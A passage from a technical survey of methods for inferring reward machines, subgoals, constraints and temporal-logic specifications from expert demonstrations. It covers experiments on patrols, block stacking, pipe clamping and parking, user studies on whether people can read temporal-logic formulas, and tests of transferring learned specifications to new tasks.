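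One of their experiments shows that equivalence can hide a difference a person would care about. A robot must stack blocks in arrangement a and then in arrangement b, without passing through arrangement d. It earns a reward of 1 per step forever if it succeeds, but only 0.2 once and nothing afterward if it passes through d. After either outcome, its actions no longer affect its reward, so it moves at random, and an observer cannot tell from its later behaviour whether it succeeded.

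More than 1,000 machines with four nodes, the true number, fitted this behaviour. So did a machine with three nodes, because success and failure can share a final node. With the experiments' discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 1 per step forever is worth 10 in total, so the smaller machine can give a reward of 10 for finishing through b and 0.2 for finishing through d. A robot trained on it would still prefer b, but someone reading the machine to learn what counts as failure would not find a separate node for it.

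### How long the histories must be

An expert could in principle behave predictably for a hundred events and then change. Shehab and colleagues prove that the learner can nevertheless stop at histories of length

|S| · u²,

where |S| is the number of environment states and u is an upper bound on the number of nodes.

In the proof, the true machine and a candidate run side by side. The expert is in one of |S| states and the two machines are each in one of at most u nodes, so there are at most |S| · u² combinations. A longer history must repeat some combination, and cutting out the events between the two occurrences gives a shorter history that ends in the same combination. So any error in the candidate that shows up in a long history also shows up in a shorter one. For the corridor the bound is 3 × 2² = 12, although the histories in the table have at most six events.

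They conclude that the algorithm returns a machine equivalent to the true one. This conclusion needs a further condition, because the proof doesn't check that the smallest machine can be given rewards that fit the expert's behaviour. For example, suppose an expert starts at one of two sites, each with its own red door and blue door, and finishes by walking through a door. Red earns 1 at one site, and blue earns 1 at the other. The expert never stands in the same place after two different histories, so there are no negative examples and the search stops at one node. A machine with one node gives each colour the same reward at both sites, so it cannot favour red at one and blue at the other. The algorithm would have to detect that no rewards work and look for another machine, but the published version has no such step.

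### Patrols and stacked blocks

The experiments used simulated experts whose exact action probabilities came from known reward machines. In the table, depth is the length of the longest history, and the "proven" depth is the theorem's bound on depth given the true number of nodes.

| Task | Nodes | States | Depth used | Proven depth | Negative examples | Solver time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
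| Patrol four rooms in order | 4 | 16 | 6 | 256 | 7,264 | 0.8 s |
| Same patrol, with a hallway | 4 | 9 | 9 | 144 | 241,435 | 2.9 s |
| Stack blocks in three arrangements in order | 3 | 60 | 9 | 540 | 31,656 | 0.6 s |
| Stack blocks, avoiding arrangement d | 4 | 60 | 8 | 960 | 24,763 | 0.5 s |

On the patrol tasks and the ordered stacking task, every solution was the true machine with its nodes renumbered. A learner can recognise that short histories were enough when all solutions are the same apart from numbering. The true machine always satisfies the conditions, so if the search allows enough nodes to include it, the only machine found must be the true one.

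The layout of the environment also affects the depth. Without the hallway, the expert can reach the patrol's last stage after the events A, B and C, but the shortest history with the hallway is A, hallway, B, hallway, C.

The no-repeat condition saved a lot of computation. Without it, the four-room patrol produced 168,341 negative examples and took the solver 7 seconds. Most of the saving came from writing fewer conditions for the solver, and the 7 seconds doesn't include the time spent writing them.

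These experts were unusually informative because they made mistakes. A guard who always visited A, B, C and D in order would never show whether going straight from A to C restarts the patrol. The maximum-entropy expert sometimes made that mistake, and its next moves showed whether the patrol had restarted.

### From exact probabilities to recordings

An observer usually has recordings of an expert rather than its exact action probabilities. Frequencies estimated from recordings almost never match exactly, even when the probabilities do, so a learner that treated every difference as real would wrongly record some pairs of histories as negative examples. A statistical test reduces these errors, but with so many pairs to compare, it would still separate some by accident. The solver must then keep each of these pairs apart, and even one can force an extra node into the machine.

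Shehab and colleagues at first left this problem open. In a later version, *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* (2025), they extend their results to a learner that has only demonstrations from an optimal policy. They also add tests on a robot arm with continuous states and on data from experiments with mice. The mouse results are harder to interpret because nobody knows the animals' true reward machine, so the inferred one can't be checked against it.

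Robotics researchers had already inferred simpler reward machines from behaviour. Shehab and colleagues describe a 2021 system for vision-based manipulation, by Camacho and others, that also learned from observed events without access to rewards. It handled tasks with a single goal, and its reward machine mainly gave the robot more frequent rewards on the way to that goal. Such tasks have few stages to put in order, so they avoid most of the patrol's difficulty.

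### Learning the events as well

In the patrol experiments, someone still had to tell the learner which room each cell belonged to. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026) removes this requirement. The learner receives only the cells the expert passed through and the expert's action probabilities after each sequence of cells.

They add a second set of yes-or-no variables that assigns each cell to an event, which determines the cell's effect on the machine. The central inference is still that if the expert acts differently in the same cell after two sequences of cells, those sequences must lead to different nodes. The sufficient length is again |S| · u². The learner needs an upper limit on the number of events, but the number of cells always works, since at worst each cell is its own event.

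The learner recovers groups of cells but doesn't name them, so someone would still have to look at a group to see that it is, say, the loading bay. In a simulated warehouse, a robot repeatedly carried goods from a pickup point to a drop-off point while avoiding a danger zone. With sequences of up to nine cells, the learner correctly separated the pickup cell, the drop-off cell, the four dangerous cells and the rest. It found 12 solutions, which differed only in how they numbered the nodes and groups. It also recovered the four rooms of the patrol, even when they had irregular shapes like Tetris pieces. These experiments recovered the groups and the machine's transitions, and left the rewards to the earlier method.

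Dropping the labels makes the problem much larger, because many sequences of cells can produce the same sequence of events. In the patrol task, the roughly 382,000 sequences of up to nine cells produced 414 million negative examples.

### Choosing which histories to query

Many of these histories are redundant. If the last few steps of a history leave the machine in the node it had already reached, those steps can't produce a new kind of negative example. Shehab and colleagues therefore start with short histories and let the learner choose which longer ones to query.

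The learner first collects machines that fit the short histories. It then looks for pairs of longer histories that end in the same cell, where half of these machines send both histories to the same node and half send them to different nodes. It queries the expert's action probabilities after each history. If the probabilities differ, it can discard every machine that sends both histories to the same node. If they match, it discards nothing, because different nodes can share the same probabilities. After up to 250 such pairs, it moves on to histories one step longer.

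On the patrol, the learner began with 1,152 candidate machines. When it used 200 candidates to choose its queries, it found the true machine, apart from renumbering, in 96.6% of 30 trials by the time histories reached 13 steps. With 100, it succeeded in 83.3%. Querying random pairs left an average of 378 candidates at the same length. In the warehouse, random queries ruled out almost nothing even at 20 steps, but when the learner used 100 candidates to choose its queries, it succeeded by 12 steps in all 15 trials.

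| Patrol | All histories | Chosen histories |
|---|---|---|
| Longest history | 9 steps | 13 steps |
| Histories stored | 382,000 | 10,300 |
| Negative examples | 414 million | 292,000 |
| Memory for negative examples | 24.8 GB | 0.15 GB |
| Average total time | 7,186 s | 3,545 s |

The time saving is about half, because the learner spent 2,350 seconds solving the initial problem with histories of up to six steps. The memory saving looks larger than it needed to be, because even when Shehab and colleagues generated all the histories, they gave the solver only a random sample of 5,000 negative examples for each final cell. The solver still found the right machine with this sample, which contained at most 80,000 of the 414 million negative examples.

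The active learner stops only when all the remaining machines are renumberings of one another. In the corridor with an expert who always starts in A, it would never stop, because the two surviving machines are equivalent but differ in more than their numbering. Shehab and colleagues suggest a future version could test for policy-equivalence instead.

The simulated expert also answered each query with exact probabilities. To query a person, an experimenter would have to recreate a particular 13-step history many times and watch what the person does next each time. The method also needs a finite list of states, so it does not yet apply directly to a robot's camera images.

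### When the event detector makes mistakes

Most robots would need a detector to turn camera images or other sensor readings into events. Suppose the detector in the corridor occasionally misses a visit to an end and records M instead. If it misses the second visit to an end, it records both A, M, B, M and A, M, A, M as A, M, M, M.

If misses are rare, the expert steps right about 39% of the time after the record A, M, M, M, compared with 73% after A, M. The learner therefore infers that the two records lead to different nodes. But under the no-repeat condition, the extra Ms change nothing, so the records must lead to the same node. No machine of any size can satisfy both conditions. Without the no-repeat condition, the learner could fit the data, but only by adding spurious stages that count how long the expert has apparently stood in the middle.

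Parac and colleagues address detection errors with Prob-IRM, a method for agents that learn by trial and error rather than from demonstrations. It first estimates how likely each event is, given the sensor readings. This matters most for rare events. If a real visit to the coffee machine happens once in 100 steps, and a detector catches 95% of real visits but raises a false alarm on 5% of other steps, only about 16% of its alarms are correct.

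Prob-IRM then treats each recorded history as an example that the machine should explain, with a penalty if it doesn't. It looks for the machine with the lowest total of description length and penalties, giving priority to histories with little uncertainty. It can therefore leave an uncertain history unexplained if explaining it would take a much more complicated machine. While acting, the agent keeps a probability for each node instead of assuming that it knows the current one. It learns a new machine when a history doesn't seem to fit the old one.

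Parac and colleagues tested this in discrete and continuous environments with different levels of noise. Prob-IRM performed about as well as agents given a handmade machine, and better than a recurrent neural network, which has to learn its own form of memory. So a method that accounts for mistakes in the labels can still learn a useful machine.

However, Prob-IRM uses information that an observer of an expert lacks. After each attempt, its agent learns whether it reached the goal, hit a dead end or did neither, and this outcome is correct even when the event labels are wrong. Shehab and colleagues' method learns only from the expert's choices, and its solver must satisfy every negative example, however doubtful. Replacing those strict conditions with penalties might make the method more tolerant of wrong labels, but it would still have no reliable outcomes to check the labels against.

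## Splitting demonstrations into subgoals

A reward machine can also represent branches and loops, but many tasks need only a list of places to visit. Suppose a corridor has five cells, numbered west to east, with a workbench in cell 1 and a tool in cell 5. A worker walks from the bench to the tool and back, so she steps east from cell 3 and later west from it. Only four of her eight steps head toward any single goal, whichever cell it is in. Two subgoals, first the tool and then the bench, explain all eight steps.

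*Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Michini and How, 2012) presents an algorithm based on this idea. The learner knows the transition probabilities and receives the demonstrations as separate state-action pairs. It assigns each pair to a subgoal, whose reward is a positive constant in one state and zero everywhere else. The number of subgoals does not have to be fixed in advance.

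### Grouping the steps

The prior over groupings is a Chinese restaurant process, named after diners who choose tables one at a time. Step i joins a group that already contains n steps with probability

n / (i − 1 + η),

and starts a new group with probability η / (i − 1 + η). Large groups therefore tend to grow, and a small η keeps the number of groups low. Each new group draws its subgoal at random, normally from the states the demonstrator visited.

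The likelihood describes a noisy expert. In state s with subgoal g, the expert takes action a with probability

exp(β Q(s, a; g)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′; g)),

where Q is the value of an action to an agent that then heads for g as efficiently as possible, and the sum covers all the available actions. Multiplying the likelihoods of all the steps by the priors for the grouping and the subgoals gives the score of a complete explanation.

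In the corridor, suppose a step toward the current subgoal has probability 0.9 and any other step 0.1. The steps are then 9⁴ = 6,561 times as likely with two subgoals as with one. With η = 1, one group of eight has 140 times the prior probability of two groups of four, and choosing a second subgoal from five cells lowers the prior probability of the two-subgoal explanation by another factor of 5. That explanation is still about nine times as probable as one with any particular single goal. After a second identical round trip, it is about 167 times as probable.

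Eight steps already have 4,140 possible groupings, so Michini and How use Gibbs sampling, a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo that redraws one unknown at a time while holding the rest fixed. Each round has two parts:

1. For each group, redraw the subgoal, favouring states that make the group's steps likely.
2. For each step, redraw the group, favouring large groups and subgoals that make the step likely.

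Suppose the learner is resampling the group for the westward step from cell 3. The other seven steps are already assigned correctly, four to the tool and three to the bench.

| Choice | Weight | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | 4 × 0.1 = 0.40 | 11% |
| Bench | 3 × 0.9 = 2.70 | 77% |
| New subgoal (average over the five cells) | 1 × 0.42 = 0.42 | 12% |

The published formula for redrawing subgoals mistakenly adds the likelihoods of the steps in a group, although the model it comes from multiplies them. For the four eastward steps, multiplying gives cell 5 an 89% chance of being drawn as the subgoal, while adding gives it only 36%.

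Considering only visited states as subgoals also saves computation. The learner can solve one planning problem for each visited state before sampling starts, while other methods solve a new one every time they adjust the reward. In one of Michini and How's tests, this preparation took 15.3 seconds and each round of sampling took 0.21 seconds, compared with 1.16 to 3.27 seconds per round for three other methods. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) notes that the likelihood still takes a lot of computation for large state spaces and long trajectories.

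### A loop on a grid

Michini and How tested the algorithm on a 20 × 20 grid with simulated demonstrators. In the main experiment, the demonstrator visited three subgoals in turn and then returned to its starting point, which was the fourth. The algorithm recovered all four subgoals from five demonstrations. None of the three methods that search for a single reward converged to one that reproduced the demonstrated actions.

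Those methods had to build their reward from the distances to the four subgoals, so the test does not rule out every possible single reward. When the demonstrations did come from a single reward (a weighted sum of distances to six points), the subgoal method performed about as well as the others.

In a simpler test with three subgoals, the learner found the right locations within 100 rounds, but its assignment of some steps to subgoals had not settled. A step that leads toward two subgoals is almost equally likely under either.

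### From subgoals to skills

A robot with a list of subgoals still has to choose which one to pursue. Šošić, Rueckert and colleagues (2018) show in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Nonparametric Spatio-Temporal Subgoal Modeling* that the 2012 model predicts the subgoal in a new state only from how many demonstrated steps are assigned to each subgoal, ignoring where the robot is. In the corridor, a robot that always chose the most common subgoal would walk to one end and stay there.

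Michini and others later added a procedure that turns the subgoals into options. An option is a skill with three parts: a policy, a set of states in which it may start, and a condition for stopping. The procedure constructs the starting and stopping sets from the distances between states and subgoals, and from the order in which the demonstrator reached the subgoals. For the worker, it would produce two options:

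- Fetch: start in any cell west of the tool, walk east, and stop in cell 5.
- Return: start in cell 5, walk west, and stop in cell 1.

In cell 3, the robot keeps following whichever option it has started, so the active option acts as the bit of memory that the key-and-door task needed. The robot can also reuse "return" after any other task that ends in cell 5.

Šošić and colleagues point out several limits of this procedure. It needs a measure of distance between states, which is easy to define for positions but not for abstract states. It cannot combine several demonstrations that don't line up in time. It also considers the order of the steps only after assigning them to subgoals, so it can mistake a slip for a change of subgoal. If the worker stumbles one cell west on her way to the tool, the learner will probably assign that step to the bench.

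Šošić and colleagues' method uses a prior under which steps that are close together are more likely to share a subgoal. One version measures closeness in space and gives each state a single subgoal, which suits an expert whose goal never changes. The other measures closeness in time, and only this version could represent the worker's two crossings of cell 3. They report that their approach did significantly better than the 2012 model on every task tested, including tasks where the true reward was spread over many states.

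Šošić and colleagues also changed the likelihood. Under the original formula, doubling the reward at a subgoal makes the expert look more reliable, although the task is the same. The formula also favours subgoals in corners. When a demonstrator walked up the middle of a grid, the original model gave a high probability to subgoals in the top corners, although nothing in the path pointed there. An agent whose moves sometimes go astray can stay in a corner more easily because the walls block some of the stray moves, so it collects the reward there more often. They avoid the scaling problem by comparing the relative advantages of the available actions.

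Reusing skills across demonstrations requires a prior that links the demonstrations. *Modeling Human Understanding of Complex Intentional Action* (2015), which models how people infer one another's subgoals, applies the restaurant idea to whole sequences of subgoals. If nine walks have followed the same sequence and the parameter corresponding to η is 1, the prior probability that the tenth will follow it too is 90%. Each action reduces the agent's reward by 2, and reaching the destination after achieving every subgoal in order adds 100. A detour of four extra steps therefore loses 8 for no benefit unless it passes through a subgoal, so it is good evidence of one.

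### Subgoals with local constraints

Subgoals specify where to go but not how to get there. A robot that has to slide a clamp along a pipe must also keep the clamp centred and aligned, but only once the clamp is on the pipe. *Inferring Task Goals and Constraints using Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Noseworthy and colleagues, 2019) extends the 2012 method to infer both subgoals and constraints from a single demonstration. Most constraint inference methods assume the reward is known, but this one derives it from the inferred subgoal.

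Each group of steps now has a subgoal and a set of constraints. A constraint requires a feature f to stay close to its average over the group:

|f − average of f| ≤ ζ,

where the tolerance ζ is chosen by trial to make the robot's behaviour resemble the demonstration. If the clamp stays about 1 mm from the pipe's centreline throughout a segment, for example, the learner can require it to remain near that distance. To impose a constraint, the learner gives every transition into a forbidden state a probability of zero and rescales the rest.

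Sampling alternates as before, except that the learner redraws each group's subgoal and constraints together. To keep this manageable, Park and colleagues first discard features that are never steady. For each group, they then consider constraining either all the remaining features or none of them.

In the main simulated test, each method learned from one demonstration on a straight pipe, then had to pass the clamp along four kinds of pipe, with 100 random starting poses for each kind. All the methods used the same kind of trajectory optimiser. For the two subgoal methods, the table gives results first with a small η, then with a large one.

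| Method | Straight | 90° bend | 180° bend | Several bends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-designed reward | 100 | 100 | 16 | 0 |
| Maximum-entropy reward | 99 | 100 | 39 | 0 |
| Subgoals only | 100, 100 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Subgoals and constraints | 100, 100 | 100, 100 | 97, 98 | 95, 98 |

Subgoals alone failed on every new pipe, even when the larger η raised their number from 3 to 17. More points along a straight pipe do not describe how to follow a bend, whereas the constraint "stay centred and aligned" applies to any shape. A real robot arm also passed a clamp along a pipe with several bends and inserted a screwdriver into a pegboard, but Park and colleagues do not report its success rate.

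The constraints were easier to find because someone had already chosen the features to measure, which were the clamp's distance from the centreline, its angle to the pipe and its progress along the pipe. With only one demonstration, a feature can also stay steady by accident, for example because the demonstrator found a certain angle comfortable. Because the learner constrains all the steady features or none, it could not drop the accidental constraint and keep the real ones. Zhang and colleagues list this method among several with few theoretical guarantees of recovering the right constraint.

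### Cutting where the motion changes

The methods above split a demonstration according to where the expert seems to be going. Krishnan, Garg and colleagues (2016), in *HIRL*, instead look for points where the way of moving changes. A driver who parks between two cars first pulls forward and then reverses, and the switch is visible in the motion itself. Their method has four steps:

1. Slide a short window along each demonstration and sort the windows into kinds of motion. A mixture of bell-shaped distributions does the sorting, and the data determine how many kinds there are.
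2. Mark a transition wherever the kind of motion changes.
3. Cluster the transitions from all the demonstrations. Each cluster becomes a transition region, which serves as a subgoal.
4. Add a record of the regions already reached to the state, and run maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning on the enlarged state.

The record is a list v of zeros and ones, in which an entry can become 1 only after the one before it. With three regions it has just four possible values, so the memory adds little to the problem. The learned reward is

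θ · f(s, a) + φ · v,

where f lists ordinary features, and θ and φ are learned weights. If a region's weight is positive, reaching it raises the reward at every later step, which gives the agent a reason to move on to the next stage.

Krishnan and colleagues tested this on simulated parking with five demonstrations. In one version the car's position, orientation and speed were observable, and in the other its speed was hidden. The table gives the best success rate each method reached during training.

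| Method | Speed visible | Speed hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for success only | 91% | 31% |
| One inferred reward | 95% | 44% |
| Segments, without an inferred reward | 99% | 93% |
| Segments and an inferred reward | 97% | 96% |

When the car could observe its speed, segments mainly made learning faster. After 1,250 practice runs, the full method succeeded 93% of the time, compared with 60% for the single inferred reward. When speed was hidden, the car could observe the same state while pulling forward and while reversing, so it needed to remember which stage it had reached. In that case, segments alone produced almost all of the improvement.

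The group's next method, *SWIRL* (2016), gives each segment a local reward that applies until the robot reaches the next transition region. It needed a third as many time steps as maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, and a fifth as many demonstrations as direct imitation, to reach a success rate of about 60%.

A change in motion is only indirect evidence of a change in goal. A driver who slows for a speed bump is still going to the same place, and a walker may pass one subgoal and continue to the next without changing pace or direction. Requiring transitions to recur across demonstrations filters out one person's stumbles, but not a slowdown that everyone makes at the same bump. Šošić and colleagues also object that the stages run separately and each passes on only its best estimate, so later stages cannot correct a segmentation error.

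### A doorway or a destination

Many segmentations can fit the same demonstration. For example, Park and colleagues' subgoal method found either 3 or 17 subgoals in one demonstration on a straight pipe, depending on η. Both versions completed all 100 trials on that pipe, so success on the original task could not show which segmentation was right.

The corridor has the same problem. Suppose the learner adds cell 3 as a stop on the way to the tool. Every route east passes through cell 3, so the steps are as likely as before. Only the prior favors the explanation without the extra stop, by 30 to 1 when η = 1. At η = 30 the two explanations are equally probable.

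A doorway that every route passes through is like cell 3. The grouping method will usually leave it out of the subgoals, which is a mistake if the expert is a guard who has to check the door. A method that looks for changes in motion may include it because everyone turns there, even if they are only passing through. In a building with a second entrance, a robot with this false subgoal would go out of its way to visit the original door.

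Unnecessary subgoals can also slow learning down. In a maze that Krishnan and colleagues built with only one route to the exit, adding segments to the inferred reward made learning 60% slower.

Limiting subgoals to visited states creates another ambiguity. If two demonstrations end before reaching the same destination, the learner has to give each its own subgoal, even though a single subgoal at that destination would explain both.

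A subgoal can also stand in for a constraint. If someone walks around a wet patch of floor, the learner can explain the path with a constraint against stepping on the patch or with a subgoal beside it. Once the floor dries, a robot that has learned the subgoal will still take the detour.

Demonstrations from different starting points can settle some of these cases. If a guard who starts on the far side of the door still walks back to it before moving on, the door is a destination. If people who start there go straight to the tool, the door was only on their way.

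## Whether people can read learned specifications and whether these transfer to new tasks

Supporters of formulas and automata argue that engineers can read and correct these specifications, and can reuse good ones on other tasks. For example, an engineer reading a learned list of subgoals might notice that it includes a doorway the expert merely walked through, and delete it before a robot uses the list. Supporters argue that nobody could find that mistake by looking at the weights of a reward network.

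### The case for readable specifications

Critics of inverse reinforcement learning, especially of its use in robots that have to learn ethical behaviour, say that human instructors may find a reward function hard to understand and correct. Kasenberg and Scheutz respond to this criticism by presenting formulas as an interpretable alternative. Xu and colleagues similarly argue that their reward automata, which a practitioner can convert into ordinary finite automata, are easier to reason about than neural networks.

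Every symbol in "eventually the key, and from then on eventually the door" stands for something a person can recognise, so a reader can identify and change a wrong clause. A program can then check the corrected formula against a model of the robot before the robot moves. Shah and colleagues found irrelevant clauses in their air-combat formula by reading it, but they already knew what the formula should specify.

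*STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) identified 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that described temporal-logic specifications as interpretable. Three cited research on people to support the claim, and none of the 25 had anyone except its own authors interpret a specification.

### Sixty-two people and a game of capture the flag

Siu and colleagues then ran such a test with 62 adults recruited from the general public and from formal-methods research groups. Each participant judged 30 of 60 possible cases. Each case showed a grid with a blue team, a flag and sometimes red opponents that never moved, along with a specification in signal temporal logic (STL), a relative of LTL with numerical limits and time windows. Blue could follow any plan that satisfied the specification, and it won by bringing the flag home without running into red.

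Participants had to decide whether every permitted plan would win, whether some permitted plan could lose, or whether no plan could satisfy the specification. They saw each specification as a raw formula, as indented English text or as a decision tree. They earned extra money for correct answers.

On average, participants got 13.6 of the 30 cases right, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the 60 specifications were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50%.

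Participants judged specifications valid more often than not, even when the specifications allowed blue to lose, so most of their errors were false approvals. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. In the corridor with the key and the door, for example, the formula "eventually the door" permits fetching the key first, which succeeds, but also walking straight to the door, which fails. A reader who thinks only of the first plan will approve a bad specification, which is more dangerous in a safety check than rejecting a good one.

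Familiarity with formal methods predicted higher accuracy, but the rank correlation was only 0.28. The 13 participants with the most familiarity were very confident, and no less confident when they were wrong. Education was a significant predictor in the main analysis but not in a simpler follow-up test. Age, format and complexity were not significant predictors. Participants preferred the English text but were no more accurate with it, so unfamiliar symbols can't be the only cause of their errors. The study tested the effect of complexity only on specifications of 17 to 49 symbols, and most mobile robots would need longer ones.

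### What people get wrong about LTL

Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) identified some specific misunderstandings of LTL in *Little Tricky Logic*. Two members of the team had attended a talk in which a roboticist made a mistake while introducing LTL, and nobody there seemed to notice. The team used answers from 90 students to develop their questions, then tested three more groups. All the participants had some training in LTL, and most of the researchers among them worked in formal methods.

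| Group | Errors in putting formulas into English | Errors in writing formulas from English |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students, thinking aloud | 24% | 47% |

The most common error in writing formulas was leaving out "always". Someone who wants blue to be on whenever red is on may write "red implies blue", which constrains only the first moment. When reading formulas, many students thought "p until q" can hold even if q never happens, but standard LTL requires q to happen. Shah and colleagues' table-setting clause, which allows no bowl until the small plate is down, therefore requires the plate. A reader with this misconception would think the clause accepts a table with neither dish.

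These participants read formulas much more accurately than Siu and colleagues' participants judged them. Training probably explains part of the difference, but the tasks also differed. Someone can translate a formula correctly without working out everything it permits. Siu and colleagues describe a similar gap in an earlier study, where students learning another formal language, Z, interpreted symbols correctly 89% of the time but incomplete operations only 63% of the time.

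### Attempts to help readers

*STL: Still Tricky Logic*, a follow-up by Hurley, Paleja and colleagues from the same laboratory as the capture-the-flag study, tried active learning, a standard teaching method in which students work through problems themselves. Participants again judged whether a specification guaranteed a win, in a game where an agent had to reach an objective within 30 steps without coming within one space of a stationary opponent. One group steered the agent along example paths before answering, a second did the same with feedback, and a third answered without steering the agent or receiving feedback.

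Overall accuracy was 65%, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, and the three groups did not differ significantly. The increase from 45% doesn't show that people had learned to read specifications better, because the game was different. Feedback may have helped so little because the program could only check paths that participants thought of. To reject a bad specification, they still had to come up with a losing path.

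Greenman and colleagues' students had misunderstood an operator called "after", which refers to the next state, so the course renamed it "next_state". Later answers suggest the new name helped, although they came from a different and much smaller group. Siu and colleagues propose showing people several specifications and asking which is right, or showing example runs beside each specification. They also suggest learning from how auditors are trained to look for broken rules, but they tested none of these ideas.

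### An exact meaning is not a correct prediction

Because a formula has an exact meaning, a computer can do the task that most of these participants found difficult. Given a model of the game and a definition of winning, it can search the plans a formula permits for one that loses. For "eventually the door", it would return the plan of walking straight to the door. It would also detect a formula that no plan can satisfy, like the one that Kasenberg and Scheutz's state-based learner usually returned.

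But someone has to define winning before a program can check for it. Hurley and colleagues distinguish verification, which checks a system against stated requirements, from validation, which checks whether the system does what people want. Winning their game was easy to define, but they used it to stand for wishes that are harder to put into code, such as watching out for nearby cyclists. An engineer who writes such a requirement in temporal logic is doing the task on which even the researchers in Greenman and colleagues' study made errors 28% of the time. If the engineer makes an error, the program will still check the system perfectly, but against the wrong requirement.

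The evidence against readability has limits too. These studies mostly used specifications that people had written, and ones that an algorithm has learned from demonstrations may be harder to read. Siu and colleagues quote a learned formula whose first clause requires a variable z to stay below 1.69 from time 470 to time 491, and it's not obvious how an engineer would interpret those numbers. But an engineer who has worked with one robot for years would know the events better than a volunteer who has just learned the rules of a game. Siu and colleagues also did not test diagrams of automata. None of the three studies asked people to predict behaviour from a reward function, so formulas could be hard to read and still be easier than reward functions.

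### What has to stay the same for a specification to transfer

The formula for the key and the door does not mention any cells, so an engineer can reuse it in another building if the labelling function there reports the same two events with the same meanings. If the new "door" label also covers cupboard doors, the robot can satisfy the formula by fetching the key and opening a cupboard.

If the layout or the dynamics change, for example because the floor becomes slippery, a planner can compute a new policy for the same formula. Two specifications also keep their meanings when joined with "and", as in the earlier example of visiting two rooms.

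This assumes that the specification is right. A false ordering learned from one person's habit will transfer as easily as a real rule, and so will a constraint that partly reflects the demonstrating robot's brakes.

### An early test with green and yellow regions

*Transfer of Temporal Logic Formulas in Reinforcement Learning* (Xu and Topcu, 2019) is an early demonstration of transfer between tasks that differ in location and timing. Its agents learned by trial and error, not from an expert. In the first task, a robot on a 9 × 9 grid had to stay in a green region for at least 4 time units and then reach a yellow region, all within 40 time units. In the second task, the regions were in different places and the robot had to stay in the green one for 5 time units. The robot did not know where the regions were in either task.

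The method first collects successful and unsuccessful attempts at each task and searches for a formula that separates them. The formula for the first task was roughly "between times 1 and 15, enter the green region and stay for 4, then reach the yellow region between times 21 and 39". For the second task, the learner keeps the operators in the same order and fits new regions and times. If one copy of the old structure isn't enough, it can join several with "or".

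The formula then becomes an automaton with clocks, which gives the robot the memory it needs. The learner can also copy action values from the first task. It matches each new situation to the old one at the same stage that has the most similar clock readings and position relative to the next region.

| Agent in the second task | Average episodes to reach the best policy |
|---|---|
| Remembers its last few positions, no formula | 834,590 |
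| Uses the inferred formula | 13,850 |
| Uses the formula and the copied values | 2,220 |

The formula reduced the number of episodes by a factor of 60, and copying the values reduced it by another factor of 6. But these counts evidently leave out the 10,000 episodes that the method used to collect attempts at the second task, since the count with copied values is only 2,220. With those episodes included, copying the values reduced the total only from about 23,900 to 12,200. Training on the first task would add more episodes.

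The quality of the formula mattered a great deal. Xu and Topcu also tried a formula they inferred without a preference for specific formulas, and its yellow region was much too large. An agent using it did better at first than the agent without a formula, but had not found the best policy after 2 million episodes.

In a second experiment, the robot moved from a 5 × 5 grid to a 7 × 7 one, where it could choose which of two bases to keep returning to. Copied values reduced the number of episodes it needed to earn high rewards from 1,540 to 610, but reaching the best policy took about 6,000 episodes with or without them. The robot had the same actions and chances of slipping in the old and new tasks, so neither experiment tested a change in dynamics.

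### One machine for any number of checkpoints

Xu and Topcu's method fits a new formula for each task. Ardon and colleagues instead aim to learn a reward machine that an agent can reuse unchanged when the number of objects changes. In their method, FORM, a transition can require "some blue checkpoint", "all yellow checkpoints", or a particular checkpoint identified by number.

The condition "some blue checkpoint" is true when the agent steps on a blue checkpoint. The agent visits checkpoints one at a time, so to check "all yellow checkpoints", the machine keeps a list of everything the agent has observed since the current stage began. When the list contains every yellow checkpoint, the machine moves to the next stage and clears the list.

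The agent must also track which yellow checkpoints it has visited, so FORM adds one bit per checkpoint to the agent's state during that stage. The policy's input then encodes the many combinations of visited checkpoints that make an ordinary machine so large.

The learner infers the machine from the agent's own attempts, using a program that searches for logical rules consistent with all of them. A separate policy handles each stage, and the policies that contributed to a success share its reward equally. Ardon and colleagues compared this method with learning an ordinary reward machine on three tasks in a grid of coloured checkpoints.

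| Task | FORM | Ordinary reward machine |
|---|---|---|
| Visit both yellow checkpoints, then the goal | Correct machine, faster policy learning | Correct machine, but with more stages |
| Visit any green checkpoint except number 12, then the goal, without touching lava | Correct machine | Correct machine, similar performance |
| Visit any blue checkpoint, all yellow ones, number 7, then the goal | Correct machine | Ran out of time |

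First-order logic helped when it made the machine smaller. It gave no advantage in the lava task, where both machines had the same number of states.

For the transfer test, Ardon and colleagues reused the machine and policies from the first task while increasing the number of yellow checkpoints from two to four and then to six. They kept the policy for walking to the goal and continued training the one for visiting yellow checkpoints. In both cases, the agent learned much faster than it did from scratch. Because the test reused the machine and the policies together, it does not show how much each contributed. The colours, their labels and the final goal also stayed the same.

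A learner with only an expert's demonstrations would face a further ambiguity. The rules "visit all yellow checkpoints" and "visit checkpoints 0 and 1" describe the same behaviour on a grid with two yellow checkpoints, numbered 0 and 1, but require different routes on a grid with four. To find out which rule the expert is following, someone has to add a third yellow checkpoint away from the usual route and see whether the expert goes to it.
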